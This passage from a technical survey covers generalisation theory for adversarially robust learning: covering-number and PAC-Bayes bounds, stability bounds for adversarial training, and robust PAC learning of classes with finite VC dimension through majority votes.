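Capping the norms reduced the robust gap and improved test accuracy in all four adversarial cases, which is the best evidence here that the size of the weights affects robust generalisation. The effect was still far smaller than the change in the bounds. On AlexNet, the cap made the bounds for adversarial training, which include the gradient factor, about 100,000 times tighter. It made the standard bound about 100 times tighter, but the standard gap stayed at 21 points.

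Some of the narrowing also came from a poorer fit to the training data. For ResNet under ℓ∞ attack, the gap fell by 35 points, of which 26 came from lower training accuracy and 9 from higher test accuracy. In one MNIST experiment, with a single hidden layer and a one-step attack, the cap made the network easier to train, which raised test accuracy from 88% to 96% but widened the gap from 0 to 4 points.

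Kim and colleagues found a weak correlation between spectral norms and the robust gap, but they compared only adversarially trained networks. Larger norms could still explain part of the difference between ordinary and adversarial training.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues tried to shrink the norms with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Generalisation improved, but the networks fit the training data less well, and at a weight decay of 0.01 training failed completely. They suspect that a network with small weights cannot fit the attacked training images, but note that confirming this would take much larger experiments. If they are right, large norms arise partly from fitting a harder training set, and that difficulty may also contribute to the gap.

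## Deep networks, covering-number bounds: the width and dimension factors

The worst-input inequality was enough to make the robust PAC-Bayes bound match the standard one. Covering-number bounds were harder to match, because the standard proof fits its approximation of each layer to the training inputs, which an adversary changes. Earlier robust covering-number bounds for deep networks had an extra factor that grew with the width h or the input dimension d. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) removed this factor, but the standard bound it matched is not the best available.

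### Approximating a layer by a sparse average

The standard proof is in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017). It uses a finite list of networks such that every network in the class gives nearly the same outputs on the n training examples as some network on the list. A shorter list gives a smaller bound.

The obvious way to build the list is to restrict every weight to a grid of values. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so even ten values per weight give a list whose length has a natural logarithm of 2.3 million. Maurey's lemma, a result about approximating averages by sparse averages, gives a much shorter list. Let a be the entrywise ℓ1 norm of the weight matrix W, the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

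1. Pick one entry of W at random, with probability proportional to its absolute value. Write down a matrix with a in that position, carrying the sign of the entry, and zeros everywhere else. On average, this matrix equals W.
2. Draw k such matrices independently and average them.
3. Let X hold the layer's inputs for all n examples, and let b be the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. The typical distance between the average's outputs and the true outputs WX is at most ab/√k. At least one set of draws must do as well as the typical one.

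The list consists of every average these draws could produce. With k = 100, the error is at most a tenth of ab, and the logarithm of the list's length is at most 100·ln(2,000,000), or about 1,450. The layer's size appears only inside the logarithm.

Bartlett and colleagues then carry the error through the layers, much as in the PAC-Bayes proof, and divide the permitted error among them in the way that keeps the combined list shortest. If η is the permitted error in the final outputs, the logarithm of the list's length is at most

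(nB²·ln(2h²)/η²) · (product of all ‖W_i‖²) · (sum of all (a_i/‖W_i‖)^(2/3))³,

where a_i is the ℓ1 norm of layer i and h counts the input as a layer. Dudley's integral turns this into a bound on Rademacher complexity. Ignoring logarithms and a small term for the confidence level, the result is

err(f) − err_n,γ(f) ≤ order of (B/(γ√n)) · (product of all ‖W_i‖) · (sum of all (a_i/‖W_i‖)^(2/3))^(3/2).

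This standard bound has not been shown to match the true complexity of the class. Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which contains the product of the spectral norms but not the sum from the standard bound.

### Inputs that depend on the weights

In the standard proof, the approximated earlier layers produce a fixed set of inputs for the next layer, and the sparse average only has to be accurate on those inputs. Under attack, the inputs depend on the weights of every layer, including later ones. Xiao, Fan and colleagues describe the same obstacle for layer peeling, which bounds the Rademacher complexity by removing one layer at a time. The worst input for the first L − 1 layers is generally not the worst input for the whole network.

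A list of models built at the sample points can fail badly when an adversary can move the inputs, even if each model has only one weight. Let f(x) = wx, and suppose that every training input is 0. Every such model outputs 0 on the training data, so a list containing just one of them represents them all exactly. If the adversary can move each input by up to 1, the worst-case margin becomes −|w|, which differs from model to model, so one model no longer represents the others.

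### Surrogate losses

One way to avoid the problem is to replace the worst-case loss with a surrogate loss that has no maximum in it. Xiao, Sun and colleagues review three such surrogates. Khim and Loh used a "tree transformation", which takes the maximum separately at each layer. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the search for the worst perturbation with an easier problem. Their bound has no explicit factor of d if the first layer's ℓ1 norm is limited.

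Both surrogates are at least as large as the robust loss, so they do give a guarantee:

true robust loss ≤ true surrogate loss ≤ training surrogate loss + complexity term.

This limits the robust loss but not the robust gap. If the training surrogate loss is 0.6 and the training robust loss is 0.1, the guarantee allows a robust gap of 0.5 even with unlimited data.

The third surrogate, from Gao and Wang (2021), is the loss after a single gradient step. It has the opposite fault, because the step reaches only one point of the perturbation set, where the loss may be lower than the worst case. A bound on this surrogate therefore does not bound robust error. The analysis also relies on the minimum gradient length κ that made the 2018 PAC-Bayes bound infinite.

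### Bounds with extra width or dimension

Other groups kept the true robust loss and accepted a larger bound. According to Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Awasthi and colleagues proved a bound for two-layer networks with an extra factor of 1 + √(d(h + 1)). For CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072) and 1,000 hidden units (h = 1,000), this factor is about 1,750. A second version of the bound has no width factor but needs further assumptions about the weights.

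Xiao, Fan and colleagues reached deep networks in 2022 by approximating the weights directly instead of the layers' outputs. If two networks have nearly equal weights, the worst-input inequality guarantees that their robust losses are close, wherever the adversary moves the inputs. But a layer has up to h² weights, so the logarithm of the list grows as h², and its square root puts a factor of h into the bound:

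order of (B + ε)·h·√(L ln L)·(product of the Frobenius norms)/√n.

If every weight matrix has rank r, the factor falls to √(rh).

The version published in 2026 attributes the wider robust gap of VGG-19 to the part of this bound that does not depend on training, and describes that part as unavoidable. But that part includes h, and the theorems do not show that h is necessary. The paper's lower bound, which holds for a suitable activation function and dataset, is of order (B + ε) times the product of the norms over √n, with no factor of h. The standard bound used for comparison has no factor of h either, so the comparison partly reflects a difference between the two proofs.

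Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) instead placed a grid on the perturbation set. They replaced each training example with a perturbed copy for each grid point, then applied a standard argument to the enlarged but fixed dataset. The number of grid points is exponential in d, and the bound depends on the square root of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Xiao, Sun and colleagues therefore calculate an extra factor of at least order √(Ld), which is about 240 for a 19-layer network on CIFAR-10.

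### The uniform covering number

Xiao, Sun and colleagues wanted to keep Maurey's lemma because with it the width enters the bound only through a logarithm. They defined a uniform cover as a finite list of matrices such that, for every permitted input X and every W, some W′ on the list puts W′X within η of WX. The list of sparse averages is a uniform cover because it is built without using the data.

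The rest of the proof follows the standard one. Take any network and an approximation to it from the lists. The worst-input inequality reduces the difference between their robust losses to a difference at one perturbed input, and the error then passes through the layers as before. The result is

rob(f) − rob_n,γ(f) ≤ order of (D/(γ√n)) · (product of all ‖W_i‖) · (sum of all (a_i/‖W_i‖)^(2/3))^(3/2),

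where D is again the length of the longest input the adversary can use. The formula is the standard one with D in place of B. For CIFAR-10 and the usual ℓ∞ attack, the ε√d in D makes it only about 6% larger than B.

### One matrix for every input

This argument has a gap. The definition of a uniform cover allows the approximating matrix W′ to change with X, and the published proof chooses W′ after X. But the worst-input inequality compares the two networks at an input that may be the worst for the approximating network. That input depends on W′, so W′ has to be chosen first.

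The order matters. Suppose a unit's true weights are (0, 0) and the list contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second candidate gives the correct output of 0 on the input (1, 0), and the first does on the input (0, 1). The list therefore contains a perfect approximation for each of these inputs. But an adversary who sees the chosen candidate first can always pick the input that matches it and cause an error of 1.

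Maurey's lemma itself repairs the proof, if one applies it to W instead of to the product WX. The matrices in the random draws each have Frobenius norm a, so some average W′ of k of them satisfies

‖W − W′‖_F ≤ a/√k.

For every X of size at most b, the outputs then differ by at most ‖W − W′‖_F · b ≤ ab/√k. The error, k and the list are the same as before, but now one matrix works for every input. The chosen average may slightly exceed the spectral norm limit. Replacing it with the nearest matrix in the class at most doubles the error, which changes only the constant.

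The repaired proof is simpler than the original because it approximates the weights directly, as Xiao, Fan and colleagues did in 2022. Their factor of h came from covering a Frobenius-norm ball with a grid-like list. When the ℓ1 norm is bounded, Maurey's lemma gives a shorter list at coarse accuracies. *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (2024) also uses Maurey's lemma to cover a set of parameters and so control adversarial losses, but for a different kind of model.

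### Which standard bound the result matches

Bartlett and colleagues proved two versions of their bound. The preprint used the entrywise ℓ1 norm, and *Bridging the Gap* matches that version. The final paper replaced that norm with the (2,1) norm, which sums the Euclidean lengths of the rows of W. Each row holds the incoming weights of one unit. The table compares the norms for two small layers, each with four inputs and two units.

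| Incoming weights of the two units | ℓ1 norm | (2,1) norm |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | 4 |

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are equal when each unit has only one nonzero input weight. When a unit spreads its weight evenly over d inputs, the ℓ1 norm is √d times the ℓ2 norm, or about 55 times for a first layer on CIFAR-10. In deeper layers the factor can reach √h.

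The final version can use the smaller norm because it adapts the random draws to the data. An input coordinate that is small across the training set contributes little to the outputs, so the draws can pick its weights less often. Under attack, the sizes of the coordinates in the deeper layers depend on the weights and the perturbation, so there is no fixed set of sizes to adapt the draws to.

The two norms are not close for dense weights, although Xiao, Sun and colleagues describe them as close and therefore call the distinction relatively minor. Bartlett and colleagues found that switching norms made a negligible difference to their experiments. But those experiments compared the shapes and positions of margin distributions for nearly identical networks, and a factor common to all the networks would not affect such a comparison.

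The choice of norm also affects how the new bound compares with older robust ones. *Bridging the Gap* reports a strict improvement on the bound of Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, which uses the (2,1) norm, because the ℓ1 norm is at most √d times larger and the older bound has an extra factor of at least √(Ld). For dense weights, the larger ℓ1 norm offsets much of the saving from removing the dimension factor. The comparison assumes that no layer is much wider than the input.

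The covering bound compares less favourably with the robust PAC-Bayes bound of 2023. Bartlett and colleagues showed that their (2,1) version is never worse than the standard PAC-Bayes bound, ignoring logarithmic factors, but this does not hold for the ℓ1 version. Suppose that all layers are alike and each has q non-zero weights of equal size. The ℓ1 norm is then √q times the Frobenius norm, while the PAC-Bayes bound has √h times the Frobenius norm in the same place. The covering bound is therefore smaller only if q is below h, which means fewer than one non-zero weight per unit on average. For fully dense layers, the covering bound is larger by a factor of √h.

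The bound is therefore logarithmic in the width when the norms are held fixed, but in a layer of 1,000 units the ratio a_i/‖W_i‖ can be anything from 1 to about 32,000. The same is true of the standard ℓ1 bound, so this is not a difference between robust and standard learning, but it limits what we can infer about real networks from the match between the two bounds. The conference abstract of *Bridging the Gap* concludes that the complexity of standard and robust generalisation is nearly identical. The theorem shows this for two upper bounds, neither of which has a matching lower bound.

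Results for linear classifiers suggest that at least some of the remaining difference comes from the proof. A linear classifier has one row of weights, so its (2,1) norm is the Euclidean norm. Awasthi and colleagues showed that under a Euclidean attack and a Euclidean limit on the weights, robustness adds no dependence on d. The ℓ1 bound can be larger by a factor of √d for the same classifiers.

A list that must work for every input up to a given length cannot recover the better result, because it must approximate the weights in every direction. Covering a d-dimensional ball to within a tenth of its radius takes at least 10^d points. For d = 3,072, the natural logarithm of that number is about 7,100, whereas Maurey's lemma gives a list for one fixed dataset, at the same relative accuracy, whose size has a logarithm of at most about 870. A robust (2,1) bound would therefore need a list that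 depends more on the actual data. Nobody appears to have proved such a bound for deep networks.

### Covers that hold for all inputs

A cover in the uniform norm does not depend on the adversary. In this norm, the distance between two networks is the largest difference between their outputs at any input in the domain. If this distance is at most η, the networks differ by at most η at whatever point an adversary chooses. If the loss changes no faster than the output, the worst-input inequality implies that their worst-case losses also differ by at most η. The same list of networks therefore covers the standard losses and the adversarial losses for every attack radius, as long as the perturbed inputs stay in the domain. In the one-weight example, the list has to include many values of w, because the models disagree away from 0.

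*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) had already used such a cover for deep networks, with a logarithm that grows with up to h² weights per layer. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, worked out how far one can reduce this count when every weight has a fixed maximum size. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so each hidden unit makes one parameter redundant. Reordering the units in a layer also leaves the function unchanged. For a fully connected network with S parameters and H hidden units, the logarithm of the shortest list is about

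(S − H)·ln(1/η)

for small η, plus a constant that takes the reorderings into account. Deng and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same S − H, so no cleverer list in this norm can remove it.

The saving is small for wide networks. With 3,072 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and a single output, S is 3,074,001 and H is 1,000. Dudley's integral gives a bound of order √((S − H)/n), up to logarithms, on both the standard and the robust gap. With 50,000 training images, this is about 8 before constants, so the bound is vacuous for both.

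These two bounds are identical, and B does not even change to D, because the standard bound already covers every possible input. The sample-based list of Bartlett and colleagues can be much shorter at coarse accuracies because it does not account for what networks do away from the training data, where the adversary acts. The lower bound of Deng and colleagues is on the length of the list, so it does not show that any trained network has a gap of that size.

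## Gradient training: a term that does not shrink with more data

Covering-number bounds hold for every network in a class, regardless of how it was trained. Stability bounds depend on the training procedure, specifically on how much the trained model changes when one training example changes. For adversarial training by gradient descent, these bounds contain a term that grows with ε and training time but does not fall as n grows. Lower bounds show that gradient descent can be this unstable, but other algorithms for the same problem avoid the term.

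### Replacing one training example

An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the trained model's expected loss only slightly, whatever example we measure the loss on. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) used this property in *Train faster, generalize better* to bound the generalisation gap of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using one randomly chosen example at a time.

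Comparing two models shows why stability limits the gap between training and test loss. One is trained on the full training set, and the other on the same set with example i replaced by a fresh one. The first model's loss on example i is part of its training loss. The second model never saw example i, so its loss on that example equals its test loss on average. If the two models' losses on example i differ by at most 0.02 on average, the expected gap is at most 0.02.

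Suppose that moving the weights a distance r changes the loss by at most G·r. It is then enough to bound the distance between the two models' weights. Run SGD on both training sets with the same random choices, for T steps of size λ. Most steps use the same example in both runs. If the loss is convex in the weights and smooth (its slope changes gradually), such a step cannot push the runs apart, provided λ is small enough. On average, one step in n uses the replaced example and adds at most 2λG to the distance. The result is

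expected standard gap ≤ 2G²λT/n.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states this result for steps of varying size and notes that the version for non-convex losses is much weaker.

### How an attack creates kinks

An attack can destroy smoothness even when the ordinary loss is smooth. Take a model with one weight that predicts wx for a target y, with loss (wx − y)². An adversary who can shift x by up to ε can shift the prediction by up to ε|w|, so the worst-case loss is

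(|wx − y| + ε|w|)².

The adversary's best shift changes direction at w = 0. The slope there jumps from −2xy − 2ε|y| to −2xy + 2ε|y|.

Suppose two runs start at w = −0.001 and w = 0.001, and both take one step of size 0.1 on the same example, with x = y = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Loss | Slopes | New weights | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.002 and −1.998 | 0.1992 and 0.2008 | 0.0016 |
| Worst-case | −3.0045 and −0.9995 | 0.2995 and 0.1010 | 0.1985 |

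Without an attack, the runs move slightly closer together. Under attack, they swap places and become about 100 times further apart than they were at the start. They then approach each other again until they reach another kink at w = 1, where the prediction is exactly right. This kink is also the minimum, and the slope jumps there from −0.5 to 1.5, so fixed-size steps keep carrying the runs back and forth across it.

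With one weight, the separation between the runs cannot build up, because a shared example can push them apart only by making them swap places, which never leaves them more than about 0.2 apart here. The separation can build up when there are many weights, because each kink can push the runs apart in a new direction.

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) find the same two kinks in linear regression with many weights under a Euclidean attack in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*. An ℓ∞ attack creates far more kinks because its worst-case loss contains the sum of the weights' absolute values, and so has a kink wherever any weight crosses zero.

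### Stability bounds under attack

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, had already analysed SGD on convex losses with kinks. They showed that the distance between the runs grows at most as λ√T, plus the usual λT/n. Xing and colleagues applied this result to adversarial training, which gives

expected robust gap ≤ order of G²(λ√T + λT/n).

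The λ√T part contains neither n nor ε, so the bound stays above the standard one even at ε = 0.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, took the size of the kinks into account. Suppose that moving an input a distance r changes the gradient with respect to the weights by at most M·r. A tiny change in the weights can make the adversary switch between two perturbed inputs, which are at most 2ε apart, so the gradient can jump by at most J = 2Mε. In the example above, M is 2 at w = 0, and J = 2 is exactly the jump in slope. Adding λJ to the distance at every step gives

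expected robust gap ≤ 2GMελT + 2G²λT/n.

This bound equals the standard one at ε = 0, but its extra term grows with T instead of √T, so in a long training run it can exceed the extra term in the 2021 bound. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) uses an average-case form of stability. Its bounds also grow with ε and cover standard training at ε = 0.

A small change to the 2022 proof combines the advantages of both bounds. Write D for the vector between the two runs and g for the difference between their gradients. A step on a shared example changes the squared distance by λ²‖g‖² − 2λ(D·g). Xiao and colleagues prove that D·g is at least (‖g‖ − J)²/β whenever ‖g‖ exceeds J, where β limits how fast the gradient changes apart from the jumps. For λ ≤ 1/β, the squared distance therefore grows by at most

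λ²(‖g‖² − 2(‖g‖ − J)²) ≤ 2λ²J².

If ‖g‖ is at most J, convexity limits the growth to λ²J². After T steps, the distance due to kinks is therefore at most √2·λJ√T, and the extra term in the bound on the gap becomes 2√2·GMελ√T. For 10,000 steps, this term is about 1/70 of 2GMελT.

### Evidence that the term is necessary

Bassily and colleagues proved that SGD can reach the λ√T growth. In their example, the loss is essentially the largest of the weights, or 0 if all of them are negative. Both runs start with every weight at 0, and the replaced example gives one run a tiny upward drift. Each step in that run then pushes down the largest weight, which is a different one each time. The T steps are perpendicular and have length λ, so the run ends about λ√T from the other one, which has not moved. With λ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the distance is 1, and the construction needs about as many weights as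 steps in this case.

Xiao and colleagues rescaled the kinks in this example to obtain a lower bound of order λJ√T, which matches the sharper upper bound above. They did not derive their loss from an attack, whereas Xing and colleagues did, constructing a smooth convex loss for which adversarial training is unstable at the rate λ√T.

If λ is proportional to 1/√T and the number of passes through the data is fixed, the ordinary term 2G²λT/n falls as 1/√n, but the kink term stays the same size as n grows.

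However, the lower bounds apply to the distance between weights, and distant weights can have similar losses. These bounds also depend on training long enough to use the replaced example. When T is below n, SGD may never draw that example, and the kink term in the bounds of Bassily and colleagues is multiplied by T/n.

SGD can be unstable and still perform well on test data, as a single pass through the data shows. Bassily and colleagues recall the classical result that one pass with a suitable step size reaches a test loss within order 1/√n of the best possible for convex losses, including those with kinks, but their stability bound for the same run is vacuous.

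### Algorithms that restore stability

Ordinary gradient descent becomes stable if it takes many more, much smaller steps. With λ = n^(−3/2) and T = n², both λ√T and λT/n equal 1/√n. For 50,000 images, T is 2.5 billion steps, which Xing and colleagues consider impractical. They instead add a little random noise to the weights and inputs at each step, so that training rarely lands near a kink. They prove that this helps in several linear models with Gaussian inputs.

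Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, removed the term by adding a second set of weights u, which acts as an anchor. Their algorithm minimises

training loss at w + (c/2)‖w − u‖²

over both w and u. The penalty is zero when u = w, so the best solutions are the same as before. The algorithm alternates between training w with u fixed and moving u part of the way towards w.

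For a convex loss, the penalty makes the problem for w curved enough that replacing one example moves the best w by at most 2G/(cn). The minimum over w, as a function of u, is called the Moreau envelope, and it is smooth even when the loss has kinks. For the loss |w|, the envelope is cu²/2 near zero and |u| − 1/(2c) further out, which is a V with a rounded tip and the same minimum. Steps on u therefore do not move two runs further apart, and the bound on the gap returns to order G²λT/n, where λ and T now refer to the steps on u.

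If λT is of order √n, the test loss is within order 1/√n of the best possible, which is the optimal rate for convex problems of this kind. The data, the adversary and the objective have not changed, so in the convex case the non-shrinking term comes from the training procedure rather than the learning problem.

Xiao and colleagues illustrated the difference by fitting ten weights to points from a Gaussian distribution, with the sum of absolute errors as the loss. They report that with between 10 and 100,000 points, the gap quickly converged to zero with the new algorithm but did not under SGD. The SGD curve may reflect a failure to settle at the minimum. It cannot reflect a persistent gap between training and test loss, because with only ten weights, uniform convergence forces the two losses together for every reasonable choice of weights as the number of points grows.

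Their tests on CIFAR-10 used a large residual network and AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table gives robust test accuracy for the usual adversarial loss and for TRADES, a loss with separate penalties for errors on clean images and for predictions that change under attack.

| Loss and data | SGD | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | 50.8% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial loss, extra images | 58.4% | 59.1% |
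| TRADES | 51.9% | 55.2% |
| TRADES, extra images | 59.5% | 62.8% |

Changing the algorithm added between 0.7 and 3.3 points, while the extra images added about 7.5. Even the gain from the algorithm may not come from restored stability. Stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights visited during training, is the limiting case of the new algorithm as c goes to 0. It achieves similar accuracy but has no such stability guarantee.

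### Experiments on attack size and training time

The bounds predict that the robust gap grows with both ε and T. In 2022, Xiao and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with a fixed learning rate and five values of ε. Late in training, robust test accuracy fell while training accuracy kept rising (robust overfitting), and it fell faster for larger ε. They describe the fall as close to linear in T for small ε and closer to √T for large ε. The ordinary term 2G²λT/n is linear in T, so kinks are not needed to explain the pattern at small ε.

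*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extends the 2022 bound to several computers that train together and exchange weights. Its experiments used logistic regression, which satisfies the convexity assumption, on ten computers with ten examples each and 200 features per example. The robust gap grew with both ε and T. But under the Euclidean attack used, the worst-case logistic loss has a kink only where all the weights are zero. Training soon leaves that point, so kinks are unlikely to explain the growth.

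The usual gradient attack in adversarial training keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so a tiny change in the weights can flip the perturbation. In *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, Tian and Mao (2025) replaced the sign with the smooth function tanh(γ·gradient). On CIFAR-10, smaller values of γ gave narrower generalisation gaps. Test error rose late in training with γ = 100,000 but not with γ = 10.

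The smoother attacks were also weaker. Networks trained against them remained vulnerable to the sign attack even on their own training images, so part of the narrowing comes from an easier training task. In the theory behind the experiment, Tian and Mao's bound falls as 1/n if the perturbation changes smoothly with the weights. For non-convex losses, however, the bound is loose because it contains a factor of at least 2^T after T steps, which exceeds 10³⁰ after 100 steps.

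*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering 229 models, seven datasets and ten architectures. Adversarial training generally produced larger generalisation gaps than methods that train on random perturbations. This is consistent with the stability theory, since averaging over random perturbations does not create the kinks that taking a maximum does, but also with the simpler explanation that random perturbations are easier to resist than worst-case ones.

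### Where the assumptions fail for deep networks

The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so even a step on a smooth loss can push two runs apart. To compensate, the non-convex bounds of 2022 and 2024 use steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps taken. In their main image experiments, Xiao and colleagues instead kept the learning rate at 0.1 for 100 epochs, then at 0.01 and 0.001 for 50 epochs each. The anchor method also requires c to exceed the loss's strongest downward curvature. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between this setting and practical deep learning.

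*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Arora, 2024) allows a constant step size without assuming convexity. For networks with one hidden layer, the paper obtains the same λ√T term for gradient descent and removes it with the Moreau envelope. Its theorem requires a smooth activation function and a width of at least order (λT)². With λ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the required width is a million hidden units, ignoring constant factors.

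Most of these results also assume that the ordinary loss is smooth, which is false for ReLU networks. ReLU has a kink at zero, so the ordinary loss has kinks as a function of the weights even without an adversary. The smooth-loss bound of 2G²λT/n therefore does not apply to standard training of these networks either, and a stability bound that allows for kinks can contain a term that does not shrink with more data even at ε = 0.

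## Classes of finite VC dimension: from exponential to linear sample size

For convex losses, a better training algorithm removes the term that does not shrink with more data. But better optimisation does not help with the class that Montasser and colleagues constructed in 2019, where every proper learner can fail however much data it gets. A vote over several models avoids this failure, and the two proofs from 2026 reduced the number of examples known to guarantee its success from exponential in v to linear in v.

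The theory covers binary classifiers and any perturbation set U(x) that the learner knows. The setting is realisable if some model in the class has zero robust error on the true distribution, and agnostic if we do not assume this.

### A class that no proper learner can learn

Suppose 300 inputs are far enough apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap, and all have the label +1. For each subset of 100 inputs, the class contains one classifier that outputs −1 at one point in the perturbation set of each chosen input and +1 everywhere else. The points where it outputs −1 are its flaws. None of the 300 inputs is a flaw of any classifier, and no two classifiers share a flaw.

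Every classifier in the class therefore has standard error 0, but an adversary can defeat it at 100 of the 300 inputs. The VC dimension is only 1. To label two points in every possible way, the class would need one classifier that outputs −1 at both points and another that outputs −1 at the first point only, but then the first point would be a flaw of two classifiers.

Now suppose that the data are drawn uniformly from 200 of the 300 inputs, and the learner does not know which 200. One classifier has all its flaws at the other 100 inputs, so its robust error is 0. The learner sees 100 examples and, being proper, must output a classifier from the class, with 100 flaws. It can choose one with no flaws at the inputs it has seen, but at least half of the unseen inputs belong to the distribution, and it cannot tell which. Averaged over the possible choices of the 200 inputs, at least 50 flaws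 fall on inputs in the distribution, so the expected robust error is at least 25%. RERM has a robust training error of 0 here, so its robust gap is at least 25 points on average, while its standard gap is 0.

With many more examples, the learner would see nearly all of the 200 inputs and the problem would go away. Montasser and colleagues therefore built a version with 3n inputs for every sample size n and combined them all into a single class. Classifiers from one version misclassify the inputs of every other version, so the learner gains nothing by choosing a classifier from a different version. The combined class still has v = 1. For any proper learner and every n, there is a realisable distribution on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

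The construction uses an ordinary adversary, who can move an input anywhere within a fixed distance, but a much stranger class. In the example with 300 inputs, each perturbation set has to contain about 10^81 flaws, one for each classifier that is vulnerable there. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any neural network class of practical interest behaves like this.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) makes the task easier by comparing the learner's robust error at one attack radius with the best model's robust error at a larger radius. It proves that proper learners can still fail on a class with v = 1, even if the larger radius is many times the smaller one. The paper's own learner runs RERM at the larger radius, then relabels each input with that single model's majority answer in a small neighbourhood. In the class above,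 this would remove the flaws, because they are isolated points. Its sample size is linear in v but also grows with the input dimension d.

Proper learners can succeed when perturbation sets are finite. If every set contains at most k points, RERM succeeds with a number of examples of order v·ln k, ignoring the dependence on α and smaller factors. Montasser and colleagues note that their construction makes a factor of ln k unavoidable for proper learners in some cases. Digital images have finite but very large perturbation sets. With ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so ln k is about 8,700. The guarantee for RERM is then finite, but it could require thousands of times more examples than v alone would suggest.

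### The dual VC dimension and the 2019 learner

The 2019 improper learner takes a majority vote of classifiers, and the number of classifiers it needs depends on the dual VC dimension v*. This is the ordinary VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers whose outputs take every possible combination of values as the input varies.

For classifiers that answer "positive" to the right of a cut-off on a line, v* = 1. Two such classifiers can't produce all four combinations of answers, because any input that gets a positive answer from the one with the higher cut-off also gets a positive answer from the other.

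A class can also have v = 1 and v* = 3. Take many classifiers, with one input for each combination of answers in which at most one classifier disagrees with the rest. Any three classifiers then produce all eight combinations of answers, because at most one of three can be in the minority. No four classifiers can split two against two, so v* is 3. To label two inputs in all four ways, the class would need four classifiers that split two against two on each input, so v is 1.

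In general, v* is at most 2^(v+1) − 1, which is about 2.1 million for v = 20. Some classes reach this limit, but for linear classifiers v* = v.

The 2019 learner works in the realisable setting as follows:

1. It runs RERM on every subset of the training data of a certain size, proportional to v.
2. It combines some of the resulting models by boosting, a method that keeps adding models that do well where the earlier ones did badly. At every permitted perturbation of every training example, at least 5/9 of the chosen models then give the right answer.
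3. It thins the list to about v* models, keeping a correct majority at all of these points.

The thinning step needs v* because the small list's vote shares must be close to the long list's at every input simultaneously. This is uniform convergence with the roles swapped, where the models are the sample and the inputs are the class.

The proof that the vote generalises uses compression. One can reconstruct the final vote from the k training examples used to train its members, where k is of order v·v*. If a classifier is determined by k of the n examples and is robustly right on all n, then with probability at least 1 − δ its robust error is at most

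(k·ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k).

Up to logarithmic factors, reaching a target error of α then takes v·v*/α examples. With v = 20, the product v·v* can reach 42 million. The extra factor arises in the proof because each additional voter adds about v examples to k, even though more voters should make the vote steadier. Montasser and colleagues asked whether the dependence on v could be linear and suggested that shorter compression schemes might help, but neither of the 2026 proofs uses compression.

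### Why a vote can be robust when its members are not

Suppose three models are trained on different samples, and a test input has three possible perturbations. The first model is wrong only at the first perturbation, the second only at the second, and the third only at the third. An adversary can defeat any single model by choosing the perturbation where it is wrong, so each model has a robust loss of 1 on this example. At each perturbation, two of the three models are correct, so their majority vote has a robust loss of 0.

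In the class with flaws, each flaw belongs to a single classifier. Among any three different classifiers built for the same set of inputs, at most one is flawed at any input, so their majority vote is always +1. This vote is a perfect classifier that the class does not contain.

Montasser turned this idea into a general theorem in August 2026. Consider all the models that RERM could produce from random samples of n examples. The proof separates two averages over test examples:

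- the average of the largest probability, over perturbations z in U(x), that a random one of these models is wrong at z;
- the average probability that a random one of these models is wrong at some z in U(x).

The second average is the expected robust error of a single RERM model. As n grows, the first average goes to zero for every class of finite VC dimension, but the second can stay large, as it does for the class with flaws.

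To see why, we can choose one perturbation φ(x) for each input x before drawing any training data. A model that is robustly right on its training examples is also right at φ(x) for each of them, so it has no training errors on the shifted data. The VC dimension of the shifted problem is at most v, so ordinary learning theory limits the model's errors at φ(x) on fresh examples. In the first average, the worst z depends on how the models behave as a group but not on which sample was drawn, so it is a valid choice of φ(x). In the second average, the adversary chooses z after seeing the trained model, so no φ chosen in advance can account for every z it might pick.

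A vote fails at z only if at least half of its members are wrong there, so the first average is the one that matters for voting. Montasser's learner uses bagging, a standard way of training many models on resampled data. It picks a random length t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t, and runs RERM on them. It repeats this a number of times of order v* + ln(1/δ) and takes a majority vote. In the realisable setting, the robust error is then at most of order

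(v + ln(1/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The dual VC dimension still determines the number of models, but no longer the number of examples.

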